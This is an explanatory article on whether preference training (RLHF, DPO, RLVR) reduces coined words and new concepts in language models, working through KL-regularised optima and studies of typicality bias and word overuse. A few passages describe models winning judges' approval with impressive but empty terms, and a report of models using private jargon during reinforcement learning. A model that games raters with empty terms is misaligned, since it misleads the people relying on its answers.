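# Does preference training suppress new concepts and new vocabulary in language models?

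## What preference training is and how it might affect new words

Preference training is a stage in making an AI assistant. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, ask people or other AI models to judge which answer in each pair is better, and adjust a language model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The method became famous with OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022, and most widely used chatbots have since gone through some version of it.

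Users often complain that preference-trained models sound alike. Training a model to give answers that judges prefer might also make it less likely to invent a word for something that has none, or to identify that thing in the first place. Some researchers think this happens. Others think the training leaves the ability unchanged, and there is some evidence that it can make models use more invented words.

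### From base model to assistant

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, usually 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *Lecture 1* of the AI researcher Lambert's course on preference training. The resulting base model only continues text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, answers in two sentences and stops.

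Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of that change. Developers write or gather example prompts with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers token by token. The training data includes no examples of answers to avoid.

Preference training supplies that contrast. In a sample pair from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The winning answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains it, while the losing answer says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The winner is the answer with a technical term, though the term is well established. Developers use comparisons like this when they have no correct answer to check against. Lambert's examples in *Lecture 8* of the same course are which poem is better and which tone is kinder.

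In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that judges need not share an absolute scale, because only differences count. But the single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, format and taste. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it scores whatever raters seem to like, not whether the answer solves the problem (quoted in Willison, 2024).

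The assistant model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. If developers push this too far, the model drifts into nonsense that happens to score well. To prevent this, they subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution and whose strength is set by β. The objective has an exact solution, so one can calculate what should happen to a rare word. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one.

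The judgments used in preference training now often come from language models instead of people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the preference data behind Olmo 3, an open model. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. A heuristic produced another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from multi-turn conversations. Any preferences Olmo 3 learned at this stage therefore came largely from another model.

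Many training recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that in RLVR a program checks whether a mathematical answer matches or software tests pass. Unlike preference training, RLVR doesn't reward a response for being liked, so it doesn't penalise a clumsy or made-up word in the model's working if the result is right. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 both went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and Lambert describes a general shift of computing power towards RLVR. A verbal habit in a finished model could therefore come from any of these stages, and attributing it to preference training requires ruling out the others.

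### Words, concepts and empty labels

A coinage is a new word, a new compound, or an old word given a new defined sense. A concept is the distinction that a word marks, a way of telling some cases from others. Either can easily exist without the other, though people often treat them as one thing. The history of "doomscrolling" (continually reading social media in dread of bad news) includes examples of most of the ways this can happen.

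*doomscroll / doomscrolling* (2020), an entry on the website Wordorigins, starts the etymology in July 2011, when a blogger wrote that anyone who scrolls down the comments on a Yahoo Finance article will read predictions of economic disaster. The blogger described most of the concept but did not use the word. "Doom scroll" appeared with a different meaning in April 2013, when a viewer of an American soap opera tweeted about a "doom scroll message", the text that crawls across a television screen during a news interruption. The present sense appeared on Twitter in 2018, as "doom scroll" in April and "doom-scrolling" in October. It stayed rare until 14 March 2020, when Ellen Muehlberger, a professor of classics, used "doomscrolling" in a tweet as the pandemic was closing universities. Ten days later, a Canadian newspaper explained the word to its readers.

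"Doomscrolling" had a competitor in "doomsurfing", which Merriam-Webster's *On 'Doomsurfing' and 'Doomscrolling'* quotes the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose using for the same habit that month. "Surf" had already passed from waves to television channels and then to web pages. English speakers mostly settled on "doomscrolling", which Merriam-Webster added to its dictionary in September 2023. A name becomes a convention when the parties to an exchange settle on it and keep using it in the same sense. One person can coin a word in a moment, but it becomes a convention only if other people, or at least the same speaker, use it again later.

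People can describe a concept without having a word for it. Before 2018, someone could say "I keep reading bad news on my phone and can't stop" instead of "I'm doomscrolling", and everyone would understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for inventing words for the concepts inside AI systems. They concede that a long description could probably do the same job, but they argue that descriptions are cumbersome and do not combine. For example, a language without the word "house" has no "houseboat" either. The first claim in *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, an essay on an online discussion forum, is that new distinctions naturally produce new terms. If this is right, a shortage of new words in a model's output is evidence of a shortage of new concepts. The evidence is weak, though, because a model can express a new distinction in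 a plain phrase, which a word count will miss.

The opposite case is an empty label, a coined name with no definition or distinction behind it. Suppose a manager asks a model why her team misses deadlines, and the model answers that the team has "cadence debt" without explaining what that means. The phrase sounds like a concept, but the manager could not use it to tell one team from another. A measure that counts new words would still score it as a success.

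### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that preference training suppresses new concepts contains at least three claims.

One way preference training might affect new words is by making a model's answers less varied. The essayist Gwern calls this mode collapse, and describes models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry or cannot produce random numbers. A more specific term is diversity collapse, which means that a model's answers to the same prompt differ less from one another. Researchers test for it by drawing many answers to a prompt before and after training and comparing how much they vary. It is best to measure variation in words (lexical diversity) and in meanings (semantic diversity) separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

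Whether trained models coin fewer words is a separate question from whether their answers vary less, because variety is measured across a set of answers and a single answer can contain a coinage. A model that gave every user the same reply, containing the same newly invented terms, would show no variety but would still be coining words. Coinages therefore have to be counted directly, which is fiddly. For *KoAGE*, a test of how language models handle new Korean words, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) screened candidate words against a list of 1.7 million known forms. They left out new senses of old words because a reader can observe when a form first appears, but it is hard to date when a new sense settles. Under that rule, "doomscrolling" would count but the internet sense of "surf" would not. In one of their tests, four copies of a model talk to each other as members of a simulated community, and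 a name counts only if at least two of the four report it afterwards. The test therefore partly measures whether a name has become a convention, not just whether a model coined it.

Another claim is that preference-trained models form fewer new concepts and keep fewer of them in use. This is the claim people usually care about, and it is the hardest to test. A tester would have to show that a new name marks a real distinction, that the distinction has not already been named in the literature, and that the model still uses the name in the same sense forty messages later. Evidence of diversity collapse is the easiest to collect, but it bears on this claim only indirectly.

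### The suppression view

In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis of the University of Malta write that RLHF pushes models further towards "preferred, conventional outputs" and reduces creative diversity. They write that the result is an "insurmountable novelty ceiling".

The best argument that preference training suppresses new concepts and vocabulary concerns the people who judge the answers. They have to work out what an unfamiliar term means before they can judge the answer that uses it. Hanada raises the possibility that human labelers who cannot fully follow an answer will rate it very poorly even when it is correct or insightful. Judges who can follow it may still show typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar-sounding text when quality is equal. Expertise may not remove these problems. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026)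 reports how scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses that extended their own recent papers. The scientists favoured ideas resembling their own and valued probability over novelty. Few judges could be better placed to see the worth of an unfamiliar idea, but they were not labeling training data, so this is evidence by analogy.

A reward model trained to predict such choices will score familiar wording a little higher. Training then applies that score to a great many answers that no judge reads, so a slight preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. A new term is at a further disadvantage because it takes effort to learn at first and saves effort only later, when the short name replaces a long description. Judges mostly compare single replies, so their choices seldom reflect that later benefit. In Olmo 3's recipe, only about 4% of the preference pairs came from multi-turn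 conversations.

The claim that this ceiling is "insurmountable" is much less convincing. Gallotta and colleagues attribute the ceiling partly to next-token prediction, because models select the most probable continuation. But developers usually have models sample from the distribution, so improbable combinations do appear. And if base models were already confined to frequent patterns, preference training would have little left to suppress. The argument is stronger as a comparison of the same model before and after preference training. If it holds in that form, coinage should fall at that stage, fall further when developers train longer or set a weaker KL penalty, and fall most on subjects the judges know least about. Simply asking the model for a new term should not restore the lost ability.

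### Changed defaults, or more invented words

A rival view holds that training changes only what a model does by default. The best-known version is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, from a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. LIMA's developers got good answers from a 65-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning it on just 1,000 chosen examples. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a related "elicitation" theory, in which post-training (everything after the base model) draws out what the base model already contains. To show how much it can draw out, he cites OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers updated only the post-training.

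If this is right, a trained model may coin fewer words unprompted, but a plain request or a few examples in the prompt should bring its coinages back to about the base model's level. Lambert himself expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter training recipes. He rejects the "superficial" label because base models can learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning and then score higher on a range of tests. His objection gives little support to the suppression view, because it shows that heavy training can add skills but leaves open whether it can also remove them.

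The other rival view is that training can increase invented vocabulary, because judges' tastes can favour a word as easily as penalise it. To find out why language models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", Juzek and Ward (2025) imitated the feedback procedure with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that included certain words. "Delve" is not an invented word, so the experiment shows only that preferences can make a word more frequent. The argument for invented terms relies on another risk that Hanada mentions, that judges may reward a wrong answer because it looks convincing. They could likewise prefer an answer because it uses an impressive but meaningless term. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports signs of unusual wording in frontier models, which overuse rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns.

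This view predicts that models will coin more terms after preference training, many of which name no new concept. It is compatible with much of the suppression view, because a model could stop using new terms that take readers time to understand and use more that impress them immediately. The total number of new words might then barely change while the number of new concepts fell.

It also leaves open which stage of training is responsible. If judges' tastes are the cause, the invented words should appear after the preference stage and in the replies that judges see. If checkable rewards are the cause, the words should appear during RLVR and mainly in the model's working. The second pattern fits one report, discussed in Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*. According to Anthropic, two of its 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, sometimes used invented jargon during long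 reinforcement-learning runs and went back to ordinary language when they answered people.

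## What the mathematics of preference training predicts for a rare word

Suppose a base model, asked to explain some effect, uses a coined term in 1% of its answers and a standard phrase in the other 99%. Developers then train it on judges' comparisons. If the training works perfectly, the model's new rate of using the coined term can be calculated from its original rate, how judges vote on the term, and β, the strength of the KL penalty.

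### Deriving the optimum

Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before preference training, π(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the score that the reward model gives the answer. Developers want the π that maximises

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers that the trained model gives.

Both parts are averages over the same answers, so they combine into a single average of r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β). That leaves the average of

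−β log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, Z, fixes that:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is π*. Multiplying each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives π*. In RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

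Z is the same for every answer, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The judges come in through the reward difference. Developers usually fit rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability p that a judge prefers a to b. Rearranging it gives e^(r(a) − r(b)) = p / (1 − p), so the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds of the vote. Substituting this into the ratio gives

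new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the odds of the vote to a power between 10 and 100.

### A coined term that starts at 1%

The coined term starts with odds of 1 to 99. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the standard phrase when two answers are otherwise the same, and β is 0.1. The odds of the vote are 60/40, or 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. The coined term's odds fall to about 1 to 5,700, so the model uses it in 0.02% of answers. If 60% of judges prefer the coined term instead, its odds rise by the same factor to about 58 to 99, and the model uses it in about 37% of answers. If the judges split evenly, its share stays at 1%.

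The table shows how often the fully trained model would use the coined term for other votes and other values of β.

| Judges who prefer the coined term | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7% | 0.02% | almost never |
| 45% | 0.8% | 0.14% | almost never |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 55% | 1.2% | 7% | almost always |
| 60% | 1.5% | 37% | almost always |

The judges determine whether a coined term becomes more or less likely, and the training method determines how far a given vote moves the model. According to the formula, a weaker KL penalty makes coined terms that judges like more likely and those they dislike less likely. A simple version of the suppression view would instead predict that a weaker penalty always means fewer coinages.

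A rare term does start at a disadvantage, though. At β = 0.1, about 61% of judges would have to prefer the coined term for it to become as likely as the standard phrase. A term that began at one in a million would need about 80%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that, in general, two answers end up equally likely when their reward difference equals β times the difference in the logarithms of their starting probabilities. They tested this in a small simulation with two good answers, a common one with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The condition predicted that the trained model would switch from the common answer to the better one at a β of about 0.132, and the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

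Slocum and colleagues make a stronger claim about words. They argue that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model will still choose one of them nearly all the time. This is true of a slight preference when β is very small. A vote of 52 to 48 multiplies the odds of the preferred synonym by about 3,000 when β is 0.01, but by only 2.2 when β is 0.1. If people are exactly indifferent, training doesn't change the odds, so a model that already used one synonym 99 times in 100 would continue to do so.

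Suppose the 1% consists of ten coined terms instead of one, each of which the base model uses in 0.1% of its answers. Judges prefer the standard phrase to nine of them 60% of the time, and prefer the tenth to the standard phrase 60% of the time. Training at β = 0.1 nearly eliminates the nine and raises the tenth to 5.5% of answers. Although judges disliked coined terms on average, the trained model uses them more than five times as often as before, and nearly always the same one. Preference training could therefore increase the amount of invented vocabulary while reducing its variety, so complaints about jargon and about sameness could both be accurate for the same model.

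### Why the KL penalty does little for rare words

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to where it started, which might also stop a rare word from disappearing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof that seems to support this. Because exp(r/β) is always greater than zero, the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

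GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is designed to produce mode collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof is about probabilities of exactly zero, while GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether every high-reward answer keeps a high probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, one answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Their definition of collapse is the useful one for someone using a chatbot, because at a probability of 0.02%, a user would have to read about 5,700 answers to see the coined term once.

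The penalty is also much smaller for dropping a rare word than for making it common. Removing a 1% word adds only about 0.01 to the KL divergence, because the divergence is an average over the trained model's answers, and none of those contain the word. Raising the word from 1% to 37% adds about 1.04, more than a hundred times as much. Adopting a rare word therefore has to bring a good deal of extra reward to offset the penalty, while dropping one needs almost none. GX-Chen and colleagues also examined a version of the penalty that averages over the old model's answers instead. It leads to a different formula, but they found that it doesn't guarantee variety either.

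Having no KL penalty would be worse. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that the optimal model would then give the single best answer every time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a vote of 51 to 49, which would be enough to make the model always give the majority's answer.

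### Changing the objective

Xiao and colleagues object to the penalty for a different reason: it carries over the reference model's tendencies. In the β = 1 column of the table, 60% of judges prefer the coined term, but the model uses it in only 1.5% of answers. Better data would not help, because the reward model already represents the judges perfectly. Xiao and colleagues show that the trained model's choice between two answers matches the judges' vote only if β is 1 and the reference model assigned equal probability to both answers. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the minority's preference practically disappears. A smaller β could raise the coined term's use to exactly 60%, but the right value would be different for every word.

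To look for the problem in real models, they drew pairs of answers from the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one answer in a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as they point out, the probability of an answer shrinks with every token, so two answers of different lengths will usually have very unequal probabilities regardless of the opinions in them.

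Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. In theory, the model then reproduces the judges' votes exactly, but OPT-1.3B stopped writing natural sentences when trained this way. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore restricted the bonus to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely. In their main comparison, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. However, an unfamiliar word makes an answer less probable, so an answer containing a good new term could fall below the cutoff and lose the bonus.

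Slocum and colleagues keep both ingredients but adjust them separately. A KL divergence contains an entropy part, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy part, which charges the model for answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary training gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α, and the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

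In the worked example, raising α to 0.2 while keeping β at 0.1 brings the coined term's probability back up from 0.02% to about 1.3%, even though 60% of judges still prefer the standard phrase. The change takes the square root of the term's final odds, and it does the same to the odds of every other unlikely answer, good or bad.

The ratio α/β works like temperature, the usual setting for making a model's output more random, except that it applies to whole answers instead of one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Their DPO-trained model kept naming the doctor Amelia. Raising the ordinary temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also non-words such as "felded" (a doctor "felded" her sibling's hand), which would still count as new words, as empty labels would. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 varied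 the doctor's name and kept the prose mostly readable.

They also ran larger tests of Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B models. They paired three measures of variety with three measures of quality, and the method offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings. It beat every alternative way of sampling in six of them. Plain DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. On hard grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning beat plain DPO by 10% with 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. This is some evidence that the lost variety includes useful approaches and not just wording. DPO also made the model more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and a higher α reversed this without lowering accuracy.

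GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, gives rarer answers above a quality threshold a bonus just large enough to cancel their low starting probability. In the worked example, the coined term would get a bonus of 0.1 × log 99, or about 0.46 points, if the reward model scored it above the threshold. They tested MARA by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on chatbot conversations and then giving it creative questions. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods increased variety in word sequences from 0.41 to about 0.5 on the paper's scale, but reduced variety in meaning from 0.22 to 0.19. MARA raised the number of distinctly different answers from 4.0 to as much as 4.6, although the standard errors were about 0.25, and it did not restore the variety in meaning.

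### Concentration without human judges

The same formula applies to RLVR, where a program awards 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. GX-Chen and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, two equally correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Training to that optimum suppresses incorrect answers, but it neither suppresses nor favours rare correct answers relative to common ones. This differs from *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a way to widen exploration in RLVR and lists "mode sharpening" and "low-density suppression" as consequences of the formula.

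In theory, checkable rewards therefore change vocabulary much less than votes do. Suppose reasoning that uses the coined term reaches the right result 60% of the time, and reasoning that uses the standard phrase does so 40% of the time. For small β, the trained model gives almost only correct answers, in their original proportions, so the coined term's odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and its share goes from 1% to 1.5%. A 60 to 40 vote among judges would have multiplied the odds by 58. Anthropic has reported that models invent jargon during long RLVR runs, but this formula alone gives little reason to expect that.

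Real training runs concentrate probability more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random starts, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model had already favoured. Something in the training process must have pushed the runs that settled on 2 there, because with equal rewards the optimum cannot favour an answer that was less likely at the start.

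Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that involves no judges at all. They analyse training that simply maximises average reward. Let a_i be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. They prove that, for two outcomes with probabilities p_i and p_j,

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

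A model learns from an output only when it produces it, so each output's update is its advantage multiplied by its probability. For example, a model might give a familiar correct answer 49% of the time, an unusual correct answer 1% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%. Both correct answers earn the same reward and have an advantage of 0.5, but the familiar one gets an update of 0.245 and the unusual one gets 0.005, so the gap between them widens.

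In one experiment, a model moved across a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards. One endpoint could be reached by 35 routes and the other by 7. The model reached both endpoints early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 routes almost every time. A familiar idea may have a similar advantage over a new one because there are more ready-made ways to express it, though nobody has shown this effect in language models.

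They also trained Gemma-3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, and measured what fraction of those solutions the model could produce. After training with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, it found 16% of the valid causal diagrams, 32% of the three-dimensional structures and 9.5% of the logical expressions. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had appeared in the current batch, the figures were 44%, 90% and 61%. This test is closer to the question about concepts than most tests of variety, because each solution is a different hypothesis rather than a different wording. The results show that the training objective strongly affects how many hypotheses the model produces, but they don't show how many ordinary training had removed, because the model's score before training was not reported.

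Sinha and colleagues overstate the result for a training run of limited length when they call collapse inevitable. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. If some outcomes are wrong, the advantages of the correct ones shrink as the model makes fewer mistakes, so the gap between the correct ones widens more and more slowly. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its original ratios.

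*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) predicts that the effect depends on the algorithm. It uses a different idealisation of learning, in which an answer's growth rate depends on its score but not also on its current probability. Under GRPO, equally correct answers then keep their probability ratio on average, but random sampling makes the ratio drift until one answer dominates by chance. This fits the runs that ended on 2. Under STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, the most common solution takes over. DPO pushes correct answers towards equal probability, which would help a rare term that judges accept. The DPO prediction conflicts with the exact optimum, where answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio, so the mathematics alone doesn't settle what DPO does to rare answers of equal quality.

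### From the optimum to a trained model

All these results treat an answer as a whole with a fixed reward. In practice, the coined term may be one word among several hundred, and judges compare the answer with one that differs in many other ways. A 60 to 40 vote corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.4 points. The reward model has to separate that difference from the effects of length, tone and accuracy, and it may miss it or attribute it to another feature. Slocum and colleagues also cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the dataset they used, and note that much of this is probably random error. Amplifying the majority can then usefully filter out mistakes. But the algebra is the same whether the 40% who chose the coined term understood it especially well or chose carelessly.

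A fixed reward also does not fall as the model uses a word with more people. Judges may enjoy an odd word once and find it tiresome the fiftieth time, but they usually see one pair of answers at a time, so their choices do not reflect the repetition. A habit such as one model's overuse of "goblin" could grow this way.

Developers also stop training well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias they describe, but argue that it can't remove the bias while the target itself is biased. Early stopping doesn't help a very rare term, because reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model produces. If the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a term with a 1% chance of appearing in each answer will appear at least once in about 15% of the batches. A term with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear, so judges will almost never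 be able to reward it, even if they would have loved it. Developers usually take the SFT model as the reference, so a coinage that fine-tuning made less likely starts preference training at that lower probability.

The theory gives less support to the idea that training destroys the ability to coin words, because the optimum is separate for each prompt. If a user explicitly asks for a new term, the reference model might supply one 90% of the time. Even if judges still preferred the standard phrase 60 to 40, which seems unlikely for such a request, the trained model at β = 0.1 would supply a new term in about 13% of answers, compared with 0.02% when nobody asks. In a real network, however, prompts share parameters, so a habit learned on ordinary questions could spread to explicit requests, to an extent the formula cannot predict.

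The mathematics also doesn't determine what judges reward. Typicality bias would lead them to prefer the standard phrase, but a taste for impressive terminology would favor the coined term. Small differences in preference matter. At β = 0.1, a coined term that 45% of judges prefer ends up in about one answer in 700, and one that 55% prefer in one answer in 14.

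## What human raters and reward models reward

The suppression view is right only if judges mark down unfamiliar wording in otherwise equally good answers. Studies of whole answers suggest that they do, but studies of particular words have had mixed results. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking judges to choose between an answer with a newly coined, defined term and the same answer without it.

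### Typicality bias with correctness held equal

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating, and tested whether typicality predicted which answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-probability per token that a base model gave the answer, which is higher for ordinary wording. They ran the test with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

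More typical answers tended to get higher ratings. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated higher, a win rate of about 59%. In the full set of 28,283 pairs, after adjusting for correctness, the coefficient on typicality was somewhat smaller but still clearly positive. Zhang and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

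They also checked four other preference datasets, sampling 2,500 pairs from each. In about 54% to 62% of pairs, a base model assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred answer. This evidence is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings to match on. In one of them, GPT-4 made the judgments instead of people.

Some of the measured bias is probably sound judgment, because equally correct responses in HelpSteer can still differ in quality. A base model also gives low probability to clumsy sentences and odd digressions, which a careful rater has good reason to mark down.

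The effect on a single word is also much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues' theory adds α times an answer's log-probability to its reward, so training raises the answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. But the theory uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while their estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) come from the average per token. Suppose a coined term is 22,000 times less likely than the ordinary phrase, which lowers the log-probability of a 200-token answer by 10. The average per token falls by only 0.05. With α at 0.57, the answer would win 49.3% of comparisons instead of 50%. Full training would then cut its odds by about a quarter at β = 0.1, and by about 94% at β = 0.01. If the effect is linear, typicality bias only weakly discourages one new word in a normal answer, unless the KL penalty is very weak. It discourages answers that are unusual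 throughout much more strongly.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, because the preferences themselves are biased. Collecting more comparisons would therefore not help.

### How much variety a prompt can recover

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the prompt can recover some of the lost variety. In their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that a trained model's most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, while its most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a spread of jokes similar to the spread it learned as a base model.

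One prompt in the Verbalized Sampling paper asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye,". All three stories produced by ordinary prompting were about a woman called Elara who vanished and left a cold side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email announcing a move to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting.

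They then tested Verbalized Sampling on poems at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it was still about 30% after DPO, or 66.8% of the base model's score, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting. More than two thirds of the fall under ordinary prompting came at SFT, before the model had trained on any comparisons, so typicality bias in the comparisons can't explain that part.

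A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if a trained model writes varied stories when someone asks for several, it still has the ability to write them. Training has changed which story it writes when the request leaves the choice open. The changed-default view predicts this behavior, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the suppression view, where training removes the ability.

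This evidence has limits. A third of the base model's variety did not come back, and some of that may be a real loss. Some of the gain may also come from the list format, because a model writing five answers in one reply can avoid repeating earlier ones, which it can't do across five separate requests. Producing varied poems is also different from producing new concepts. Zhang and colleagues found that variety rises further when the prompt asks only for answers below a certain probability, which seems a natural way to ask for rare words, but they did not count newly coined words.

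The stated probabilities may not matter much. When people rated the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and the version with probabilities scored 3.01. For poems the probabilities made more difference (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found Verbalized Sampling no better than asking for many answers, and sometimes worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt 77.6%. These results weaken the case for Verbalized Sampling itself, but they make a changed default easier to justify because a simpler request is enough.

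### A slight preference for fashionable words

Preference training seems to fill a model's vocabulary with words like "delve" and "intricate", which we wouldn't expect if judges simply preferred common words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly raters favour such words.

They first had the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue thousands of medical abstracts, and recorded which words the assistant used more. "Nuanced" topped the list, with 0.6 uses per million words in the base version and 51.4 in the assistant. They then had the assistant write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained well-known AI words such as "delve", and scored the rest by how many of the assistant's favoured words each contained. From these they selected 30 pairs,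 each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of an abstract, similar in content and length.

The study recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa. Nearly half were excluded for failing attention checks or going too fast, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

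Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also ran a regression that accounts for this, but it compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which is suggestive at best. If the preference is real, even one this small would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6 at β = 0.1.

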